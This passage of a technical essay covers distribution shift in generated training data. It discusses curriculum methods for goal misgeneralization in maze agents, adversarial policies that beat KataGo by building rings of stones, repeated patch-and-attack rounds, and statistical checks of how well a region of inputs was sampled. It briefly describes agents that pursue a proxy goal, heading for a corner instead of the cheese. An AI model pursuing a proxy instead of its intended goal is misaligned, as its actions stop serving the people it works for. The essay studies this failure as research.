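The new estimator can mistake an unsolvable maze for a hard one, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. An agent that had never reached a moved cheese would therefore get no extra practice at reaching one. They measured how well agents solve mazes but did not test whether agents follow a proxy, so it is unclear how often this would matter. They also found that replay methods fail in larger environments, where random generation rarely produces useful levels.

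Some developers avoid estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a level the agent solves with probability p. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. A mouse that always goes to the corner solves the ordinary levels with probability 1 and many distinguishing levels with probability 0, so all of these levels score zero. Learnability could still help early in training, while the mouse sometimes finds the moved cheese by accident, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested it against goal misgeneralization.

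## Legal but unusual positions in Go

The maze agents trained on levels from a program the developers wrote. But programs that play board games usually produce their own training data by *self-play*, in which a network plays both sides of a game and learns from the moves and the result. The network is part of the generator, so the sampling distribution changes as the network improves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Touching stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

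The rules determine exactly which positions are legal, so a computer can check any position a user enters. A 19 by 19 board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. The public training run of KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs, had reached 95 million games by July 2026, so practically every position after the opening of a new game is absent from its training games. KataGo still plays far better than any human in most of these positions.

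### Which positions self-play reaches

Self-play starts with a network that plays almost at random, and later games still include some random moves. A very wide range of legal positions therefore has some chance of occurring over a whole run, so unusual positions are in the support in this loose sense. But nobody can compute the probability of a particular position, and the strong networks that produce most of the data may have no realistic chance of reaching it.

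In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared how well agents played familiar and unusual positions in Connect Four, a game for which a solver can calculate the best moves. They trained the agents with AlphaZero, the self-play method that KataGo also follows. The agents chose one of the best available moves 78.5% of the time in their own games and 58.9% of the time in 56 positions that the researchers reached by playing random legal moves.

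Unusual positions were not always harder. Kong and colleagues also trained agents for Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid, with help from a solver. On a 10 by 11 grid, the agents made no mistakes in 60 of their own games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. On a 9 by 10 grid, they chose a wrong move about 5% of the time in their own games but made no mistakes in 34 random positions.

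Go differs from most of the earlier cases because an opponent can deliberately create unusual positions. If a pattern appears in 0.1% of self-play games and an opponent produces it in every game, the density ratio for that pattern is 1,000. The opponent can also look for a new pattern after each fix, whereas the test sets for Karel and symbolic integration stayed the same when developers retrained their networks.

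Self-play may not penalize such a weakness at all. If both copies of the network wrongly rate a group as safe, the opposing copy will not try to capture it.

### Rings of stones

A *cyclic group* is a group whose stones form a closed ring around some enemy stones. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, it can fill the ring's liberties and capture the whole ring. Small rings around a single empty point appear in almost every game, but large ones are rare. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. When one matters in a professional game, it is usually reported in Go news.

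Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo handles these rings very badly. They did not set out to study rings. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo by any legal means:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, so it does not learn to imitate KataGo.
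2. To choose a move, it searches ahead and uses KataGo's own network to predict the replies.
3. Whenever it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a stronger opponent, either a later KataGo network or the same one with more search.

The number of *visits* is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The adversary won 97% of games against a June 2022 KataGo network using 4,096 visits, and 72% when the network used 10 million. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

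The adversary wins by steering KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The adversary is otherwise a weak player that loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the strategy and can use it unaided to beat several top programs.

### Adding positions with rings

When KataGo played without search, an earlier adversary beat it by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. A rule to prevent bad play around rings would be much harder to write, so Wu added training samples instead.

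Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined how well this worked. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. As Go players found other kinds of rings, Wu added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The known attack soon stopped working. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games. But when the researchers trained the adversary further against that network, it found another kind of ring that worked. The same thing happened with two later networks. The table shows how often the newly trained adversary won each time.

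| KataGo network | Time since seeding began | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | not yet begun | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The rising percentages do not mean that KataGo was getting worse, because each adversary came from a separate training run with a different schedule, and a poorly trained adversary makes the network look safer than it is. The adversary in the last row also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network. So the December network already had this weakness, and a year of seeded games had not removed it.

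Before May 2024, Wu had added positions from the attacks on the December network. The adversary that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The added samples thus repaired KataGo's play against the attacks they came from, but not its play around rings in general.

Rebalancing the grids in Karel, by contrast, raised accuracy on all twelve narrow test sets. The new grids came from a broad distribution, while the Go positions were largely variations on known attacks. Shin and colleagues also never trained an opponent to find grids where their improved network would fail, so their repair was tested less severely.

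### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept the share of seeded games small because he had to preserve KataGo's ordinary playing strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a much larger share: starting from the June 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of games and by self-play in the rest. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo and repeated the cycle for nine rounds.

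In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and kept beating the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were weak players with a fixed trick. After the ninth round, the researchers trained the latest adversary once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

They also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. These won 81% and 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, again by capturing rings, but 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

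The extra training weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of games to the network it had started from, though it was still stronger than any human. Training on the balanced Karel grids also lowered accuracy on the standard test.

### A different architecture

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. A ring can span much of the board, so the network might be unable to recognise it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer entirely by self-play. Each of its layers can combine information from the whole board. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

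The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better. But it also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where it had far less to process.

Architecture still makes some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. Both then played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

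The training games were identical, so the number of rings in them can't explain the difference. The mixed network learned better from the same games. However, the adversary had not trained against the mixed network, and the repairs to KataGo had also looked successful until somebody trained a new adversary.

### Why the repairs did not cover all rings

Wu suspects that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. In a convolutional network, information travels across the board one neighbour at a time. The network could add each stone's liberties to a running total from its eastern neighbour and pass the sum on to the west. This method works if the group branches without closing into a loop. In a ring, the same liberties can be counted repeatedly as the totals circulate, so a group that is about to die appears to have plenty.

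To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted, which would use more of its capacity than a method that can count the same liberty twice. The two methods give the same total in nearly all self-play positions, so training barely favours the correct one.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from edited positions. When Wu broke the ring but left the enemy stones inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared, so the misjudgement depends on the closed loop and not just on the surrounded stones. Wu thought the general account was more than 70% likely, but had not confirmed that the network counts this way. The transformer's failure shows that the weakness does not depend on a convolutional network, although a transformer could learn a faulty shortcut of its own.

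Ordinary self-play did not correct the problem. Tseng and colleagues tracked their transformer and a smaller convolutional network during training, both without seeded positions. As the networks got better at normal Go, they became more vulnerable to the original adversary. One would expect this if they were perfecting a method that works in almost all positions except those with rings.

A shortage of samples is clearly part of the cause. Within two months of the first seeded games, Wu saw dramatic changes in KataGo's evaluation of many positions with rings. But the nine rounds supplied far more games with rings, and new attacks still worked. Even more training might still help, since all nine rounds together added only about 2% to the network's total training steps.

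Too little variety fits these results better. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the stones inside are alive, and in how many liberties each group has. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. An adversary needs only one that works and has little pressure to look for others after finding it, so nine rounds can produce many games with rings but only a few kinds of ring.

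Tseng and colleagues found that the successive attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A human who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them. KataGo's ability to defend against one attack did not carry over to the others as reliably, which suggests that it learned to handle particular kinds of ring but still lacked a reliable general method.

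The expected number of games with rings may then be in the thousands, while the expected number with one particular kind of ring is close to zero. To separate the effects of variety and quantity, a developer would have to keep the share of seeded games fixed and change only the number of different rings in them. Tseng and colleagues did not run this experiment.

### A common shape with a rare exception

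One attack on the December 2023 network used a rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than rings. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo could normally have recaptured, but the rule made the recapture illegal. The adversary won 91% of games this way at 512 visits.

Wu notes that the shape is fairly common in real games and that the gift is usually harmless. The rule changes the right move only when this shape occurs with a particular order of moves. When he changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, although the rule was one of its inputs. Its training games often contained the shape and always included the rule, but they almost never contained a position where the two together decided the outcome. This resembles the twenty-feature example in the first section, where one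 seven-way combination flipped the answer.

After Wu added positions from this attack, the same adversary won none of 200 games. The weakness involves only two or three moves, so it has fewer variants to cover than rings do, but the test again used the adversary that had supplied the samples.

### What the repairs achieved

The attacks did become harder. At 4,096 visits, no later adversary matched the original's 97% win rate. The adversary that attacked the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded games had left fewer weaknesses to exploit. Against the network from the nine rounds, one of the two outside adversaries stopped improving at high search settings after about 1,400 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics card), whereas the original adversary's attack had carried over quickly from low to high settings.

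Other measures are less encouraging. The same outside adversary won 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the undefended network. The successful attack on the May 2024 network took about 9% of the computing power used to train that network, including what was used for the earlier adversaries it built on, compared with 10% for the original attack.

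Adding samples has worked better for narrower problems. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that self-play rarely reaches, and this has improved its play in the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening. A developer can list much of what matters in one opening but cannot feasibly do so for every possible ring of stones.

The training process itself could also supply a wider range of starting positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, start self-play games from an archive of positions that the agent has reached in earlier games or considered while searching. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) favours positions with high regret, as in the maze experiments. These methods can start a game from a rare ring only if the agent has already reached or considered it.

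Tseng and colleagues would prefer a larger and more varied collection of attacks, but the computing power required is an obstacle. Training the adversaries in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, which might discover strategies such as the ring attack without a separate adversary.

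### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng and colleagues attacked one of its networks in 2024. Its public training run has continued, volunteers contributed larger and stronger networks in 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks in August of that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings.

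The switch to transformers may not have removed the weakness, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also had it. A convincing test would need a new adversary, trained against the current networks with at least as much effort as the earlier ones, because KataGo has already trained on positions from several of the old attacks.

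## Checks that measure how well a region was sampled

Nobody can compute how likely KataGo's self-play was to reach a particular position. But with a fixed generator, such as a grammar or a simulator, the developer can often compute how likely a particular input is, log everything that goes into training, and make the generator produce a chosen kind of input. Each of these allows a stricter test than a membership check.

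The bracket grammar from the first section is a good test case. It turns S into (S) with probability 0.3 and into x otherwise, so a million training samples would include, on average, 0.53 strings of depth 12 or more. A useful check would show that such strings are rare.

### Computing an input's probability

For a grammar, the inside algorithm described earlier gives the exact probability of any string. Each entry in its table, inside(A, i, j), is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the words from position i to position j. If a rule replaces A with two symbols B and C, then B must produce the first part of the stretch and C the rest, so

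inside(A, i, j) = sum of P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, k) × inside(C, k + 1, j)

over all such rules and all positions k where the stretch can split.

The table saves a lot of work on long strings. The bracket grammar of Schulz and colleagues can put groups such as (a) side by side as well as nest them. Ten plain groups in a row have 4,862 derivations in this grammar, but the table needs only 165 splits. If the sampler discards some strings, the developer has to set their probabilities to zero and divide the other probabilities by the share of strings that the sampler keeps.

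### Where a probability threshold goes wrong

The obvious check refuses any input whose probability is below some limit. This works in the simple bracket grammar. With a limit of one in a million, the check accepts depth 11, which has probability 1.2 in a million, and refuses depth 12, which has probability 0.4 in a million.

It works because this grammar has only one string per depth. Most generators produce huge numbers of similar inputs, so the probability of one input is a poor guide to how often training contained that kind of input. *AEP and Typicality* gives the standard example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the likeliest sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 10^−46. A particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails has a probability of about 10^−141. But there are about 10^140 sequences with 900 heads, so together they turn up in 4% of attempts,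 while all heads will in practice never turn up. A probability threshold low enough to accept 95% of fresh sequences also accepts all heads.

The same thing happens with nested brackets in the grammar of Schulz and colleagues. Ten plain groups in a row have a probability of about 2.8 in ten billion, and a single group nested 90 deep has a probability of about 3.3 in ten billion. Any probability threshold that accepts the flat string therefore also accepts the deep one. But their network did well on long flat beginnings and worse as the nesting got deeper, so probability ranks the two strings in the wrong order.

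For some generators, a threshold is useless. In the twenty-feature example, every possible input has probability 10^−20, so a threshold rejects either all of them or none.

### Typicality and its critics

Researchers found this problem in image models that compute a probability density for every image. A model trained on the CIFAR photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet never generates anything like a house number. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that the house numbers are like the all-heads sequence, and proposed refusing inputs that are either too probable or too improbable.

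Their test uses the negative logarithm of an input's probability. For the coin, this averages 469 bits, which is the distribution's *entropy*. The *typical set* contains the sequences whose value is close to the entropy. All heads has a value of 152 bits, so the test rejects it. For image models, the procedure is:

1. Average the negative log-density over the training images.
2. Average it over a batch of new images.
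3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than a limit, chosen so that only about 1% of ordinary batches exceed it.

With the model trained on photographs, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of batches of two. This is a drawback for a service that must judge one request at a time. The test also failed for a model trained on celebrity faces, because that model gave the CIFAR photographs almost the same densities as the faces.

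Knowing the generator does not remove this blind spot. The coin test only counts heads, so it accepts 900 heads followed by 100 tails, although no realistic training run would contain a sequence with all its tails at the end.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every such test fails to detect some other sources. A test reduces each input to a score, so it can do no better than guess when another source produces each score as often as the original does but concentrates on a few of the inputs that share it. The paper also treats the typical set as an arbitrary choice. If a coin favours heads, replacing one typical sequence of flips with all heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable.

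Zhang and colleagues attribute the house-number result to errors in the models. They argue that a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers no density, because nobody would draw one from that collection. A small error is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose a million inputs are possible and equally likely, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 impossible inputs. Each impossible input is then slightly more probable than each possible one, yet the average log-probability of the possible inputs falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83.

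Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show that a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. They combine the density with an estimate of how many dimensions the model's distribution has around the input. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that even a simple Gaussian model can reproduce the failures.

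If Zhang and colleagues are right, a developer with an exact generator avoids the worst of this, because the probabilities contain no estimation error and a correct membership check rejects impossible inputs. Their results are less encouraging for rare inputs inside the support. When two sources can produce some of the same inputs, no test separates them perfectly, even with exact probabilities. In one of their experiments, a partly trained model was better at telling faces from ordinary samples than the model that had generated those samples.

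In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise the more basic objection that the probability density of a continuous input depends on how the program encodes it. Suppose a simulator draws an object's mass uniformly between 1 and 100 kilograms, so that every mass has the same probability density. If the program stores the logarithm of the mass instead, the density at 100 kilograms is 100 times the density at 1 kilogram. A density threshold might now reject light objects, although the simulator still produces the same objects. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of encoding can produce practically any ranking of inputs by density.

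Zhang and colleagues reply that re-encoding can't move an impossible input into the support. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this helps much with real images, because adding even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible. A developer with a bounded generator can identify impossible inputs with a range test, but the objection about re-encoding still applies within the ranges. The objection is weaker for strings and other discrete inputs, although the developer still has to decide whether, say, 0.5 and 1/2 are the same input.

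Density thresholds do better on tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared one with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets. The threshold had the best average score, ranking a normal example above an anomalous one about 86% of the time. They attribute this to tables having fewer columns than images have pixels, and to the columns being less correlated than pixels. However, they defined failure relative to the other detectors, so they did not count one dataset where the threshold did worse than chance, because most of the others did too.

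These results may not carry over to a simulator with ten parameters, even though it resembles such a table. If the simulator draws every parameter uniformly, the extreme corner has the same density as the middle, so a density threshold cannot separate them.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that the probability of a whole region does not depend on how the inputs are encoded. But to use that probability in a check, someone has to divide the inputs into regions.

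### Counting rules and paths

A developer who logs the training data can count how often each region occurred. When a grammar defines the inputs, software testing offers useful ways to divide them into regions. *Improving Testsuites via Instrumentation* measures the share of a grammar's alternatives that a set of tests uses, and notes that covering every interaction between them is infeasible. A compromise is *k-path coverage*, which *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) uses to test how programs communicate. With k = 1, every alternative in the grammar has to occur at least once. With k = 2, every possible pair of successive alternatives has to occur, and larger values of k require longer sequences.

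The same idea gives a check on new inputs:

1. While generating the training data, count every path of k successive rules in each derivation.
2. Parse the new input and list its paths.
3. Refuse the input if any of its paths occurred less often than some minimum.

In the simple bracket grammar, a deep string is a single path of nestings. A string of depth d contains d − k + 1 paths with k successive nestings, so the expected number of these paths is 1,000,000 × 0.3^k / 0.7.

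| Successive nestings | Expected count in 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 429,000 |
| 2 | 129,000 |
| 5 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.02 |

With k = 2, the check accepts a string of depth 500, because every pair of rules in it occurred many thousands of times. With k = 12, it will usually refuse strings of depth 12 or more. The right setting depends on what the network learned, but the counts are the same whatever it learned. If the network matches brackets in general, k = 1 is enough, and the stricter check refuses inputs the network would handle correctly. If its method fails beyond depth 11, only the stricter check helps.

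The minimum number of samples a region should have is also a matter of judgement. Software testers usually check whether something occurred at all, but a network learns very little from one example. One of Charton's networks needed about 3.8 million pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 before it began to get them right.

*Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) records which functions of an ordinary program run when an input uses a given grammar rule or combination of rules. This record can help in choosing which paths to test, because a pair of rules that triggers a function neither rule triggers alone is worth testing separately. It would not help with a neural network, which usually sends every input through the same layers.

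Some researchers instead measure which neurons the test inputs activate. DeepCT tracks combinations of activated neurons, which can take a great deal of computation in large models, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, cites evidence that raising neuron coverage does not necessarily reveal more defects, so it evaluates a set of tests by the failures they expose.

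### Counting combinations of values

Simulators have no grammar rules to count, but a developer can count combinations of parameter values instead. *TestifAI* (2026) describes how software testers do this with a *covering array*, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters, while the other parameters can take any value. Testers typically choose a small t because they assume that most failures involve only a few parameters.

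The corresponding check for a training log would reject any input containing a t-way combination that never occurred in training. The table shows the effect of this check on fresh inputs in the twenty-feature example, after a million training samples.

| Features per combination | Combinations in one input | Expected count of each | Fresh inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 10,000 | practically none |
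| 4 | 4,845 | 100 | practically none |
| 5 | 15,504 | 10 | about half |
| 6 | 38,760 | 1 | practically all |

No value of t works well here. With t = 4, the check accepts almost every input, including one with the seven-way exception from the first section. With t = 5, it refuses half of the inputs on which the developer measured the model's performance. If the answer depends on the features only one or two at a time, all of those refusals are unnecessary.

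The result also depends on what counts as a parameter, as *M$^3$-Test* points out for tests that alter a picture and a question together. Suppose each can be altered in four ways, at five strengths. If the altered picture and the altered question are two parameters with 20 values each, covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If kind and strength are separate parameters, 25 tests can cover all pairs, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when a picture blurred at one particular strength appears with a misspelled question.

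For the corner of the ten-parameter simulator, a better choice is to count the parameters that are in their top tenth. A check that rejects inputs with eight or more would reject the corner and hardly any fresh inputs, because a million samples contain, on average, fewer than one such input. But a developer would have to suspect the corner before thinking of this check.

### Estimating how much is missing

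The log can also show how much the training data missed in total. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Their estimate of the probability that the next sample is of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of samples.

The reasoning is that kinds seen once are only just common enough to appear, so their number indicates how many similar kinds did not.

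Six of the twenty features have a million possible combinations of values. In a million samples, each combination has an expected count of 1, and about 368,000 will occur exactly once, so the estimate is 36.8%. The true probability that a fresh input has a new combination is also 36.8%, because that share of the combinations never occurred.

In the simple bracket grammar, a run of a million samples contains on average 0.83 strings that occur only once, which gives an estimated chance of a new string of around one in a million. This is about right, but so small an estimate is weak evidence on its own. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case. For a million samples, that is a typical error of 0.08 percentage points, hundreds of times the estimate itself.

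The missing probability itself varies little between runs. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that it exceeds its average by 0.3 percentage points or more in at most about one in 8,000 runs of a million samples each.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs to find security flaws. Böhme compares this to an ecologist counting insect species in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once indicates how many remain undiscovered. If a fuzzer has found no flaw, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that its next input will reveal one. In trials on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs as it went, which violates the assumption that samples are independent.

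*NOVA* (2026) applied the estimate to the output of AI systems that search for new knowledge. It warns that invalid outputs also count as new kinds, so the result is only an upper limit for valid ones. A developer can avoid this by counting only outputs that pass the filters.

The estimate has two problems as a check on individual inputs. First, it depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct sentence is its own kind, practically all training sentences from a large grammar occur only once, and the estimate is close to 100%. That is correct but not alarming, since networks often handle new sentences well. Second, the estimate assumes that future inputs come from the generator. In the bracket grammar, a user who sends only strings of depth 15 will almost always send kinds that don't appear in the training data.

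### Testing a region directly

The most direct way to check whether a model answers correctly in a region is to draw inputs from that region, let the generator supply the answers and count the model's mistakes. Counts of the training examples in the region describe only the training data.

The ordinary generator produces a string of depth 12 or more about once in 1.9 million draws, so collecting 3,000 of them would take about 5.6 billion draws. Forcing the first twelve choices to be (S) and then letting the generator continue as usual is much quicker, and it produces these strings in exactly the same relative proportions as the ordinary generator.

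If the model answers 3,000 of them without a mistake, its error rate on the region is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb from the first section. One mistake would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The simple grammar has only one string per depth, so 3,000 tests would repeat a handful of strings. Suppose instead that x stands for any six-digit number. The 3,000 test strings then divide up roughly like this:

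| Depth | Test strings |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2,100 |
| 13 | 630 |
| 14 | 189 |
| 15 or more | 81 |
| 20 or more (included above) | 0.2 |

The 0.1% limit on the error rate holds for this mixture, which is mostly depth 12. For depth 15 or more, the 81 correct answers support a weaker limit of about 3.7%. A model that fails on every string of depth 20 or more would still pass the whole test about 82% of the time. The density shift that worried the developer therefore also occurs within the region.

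The developer can fix this by testing each depth separately. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 tests at every depth from 12 to 20, or 27,000 in total, and the model makes no mistakes. Its error rate at any one depth is then below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all nine limits at once, each limit has to be about 0.17%. The check can then accept strings up to depth 20, however few of them occurred in training, and refuse deeper ones.

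Users may also favour particular numbers, but the tests sampled the numbers uniformly. If the model fails on only one of the 900,000 possible numbers, 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, and a user who always sends that number will always get a wrong answer.

### Inverting the grammar

Forcing twelve choices is easy when the developer already knows that depth is the problem. Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues, in *Inputs from Hell*, describe a more automatic way to produce unusual inputs that a grammar still allows:

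1. Parse some ordinary inputs and count how often they use each alternative of each rule.
2. Replace every weight with its reciprocal, so that common alternatives become rare and rare ones common.
3. Rescale the weights so that the probabilities for each symbol add up to 1.
4. Generate inputs with the new probabilities. Once an input reaches a size limit, finish it with the shortest expansions available.

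The last step is needed because the inverted grammar may otherwise never stop. For example, if the only sample is 1 * (2 + 3), the inverted grammar uses subtraction, division and the seven other digits. Every number in the sample has a single digit, so the inverted rule for whole numbers would keep adding digits forever.

Soremekun and colleagues tried this on 20 Java programs that read three common file formats, with five sample files per format. Inputs that imitated the samples triggered 96% of the methods that the samples had triggered, while inverted inputs triggered 82%. For sequences of four method calls, the shares were 90% and 47%, so the inverted inputs exercised the programs differently. One inverted input, a short, valid JavaScript statement, crashed Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine.

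Inversion works very well for the simple bracket grammar. It swaps the two probabilities, so S becomes (S) with probability 0.7. Strings of depth 12 or more then make up 1.4% of the output, so collecting 3,000 of them takes about 217,000 draws.

In the grammar of Schulz and colleagues, inversion makes deep strings even rarer, because it favours rare rules and deep strings are rare combinations of common ones. Nesting is the most common choice in this grammar, so inversion cuts its probability from 0.8 to 0.2. It also raises the probability of putting two sentences side by side from 0.3 to 0.7, and more than half of the strings would grow for ever without the size limit. The inverted grammar therefore produces long, flat strings, which the network already handled well, and hardly any deep ones.

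### Choosing features and refusing inputs

All of these checks require someone to decide which differences between inputs matter. Counts require a choice of paths or parameters, and direct tests require a choice of region. A probability threshold makes the decision implicitly, by treating every input as its own region or relying on a particular encoding. Other methods in the earlier cases had the same limitation. Shin and colleagues could rebalance the Karel data only for features they had thought of. The distances that Voigt and colleagues measured to the nearest training program depended on how they compared programs.

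A developer can automate part of the choice of features. The 2025 survey describes CIT4DNN, a method that trains a second network to compress inputs into a few numbers, divides the range of those numbers into equally dense regions, and tests combinations of regions. This finds features that describe the inputs well without human help, but the specialist model may fail for reasons that have little to do with them. The searches for hard Karel grids and integrals used the model's own failures, which is better evidence, but a person still had to decide what the search could change.

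Stricter checks also send more inputs to the larger model or a person. In the grammar of Schulz and colleagues, a threshold of one in a million would refuse almost 99% of the 100,000 strings with five groups, each nested at most ten deep. The refused strings combine common kinds of group in rare ways.

The share of fresh samples that a check refuses can be a poor guide to the share of real requests it will refuse. In the simple bracket grammar, a check that refuses depth 12 or more refuses one fresh sample in 1.9 million. If users nest with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, it refuses about one request in 4,100. A user who pastes in formulas written by another program may have every request refused. A developer should therefore measure the refusal rate on real requests and test the model directly on the regions that account for most refusals. If the model passes, the check can accept those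 regions. For tasks like integration, where a program can verify the answer, the developer can let the model attempt every request and refuse only the answers that fail verification.
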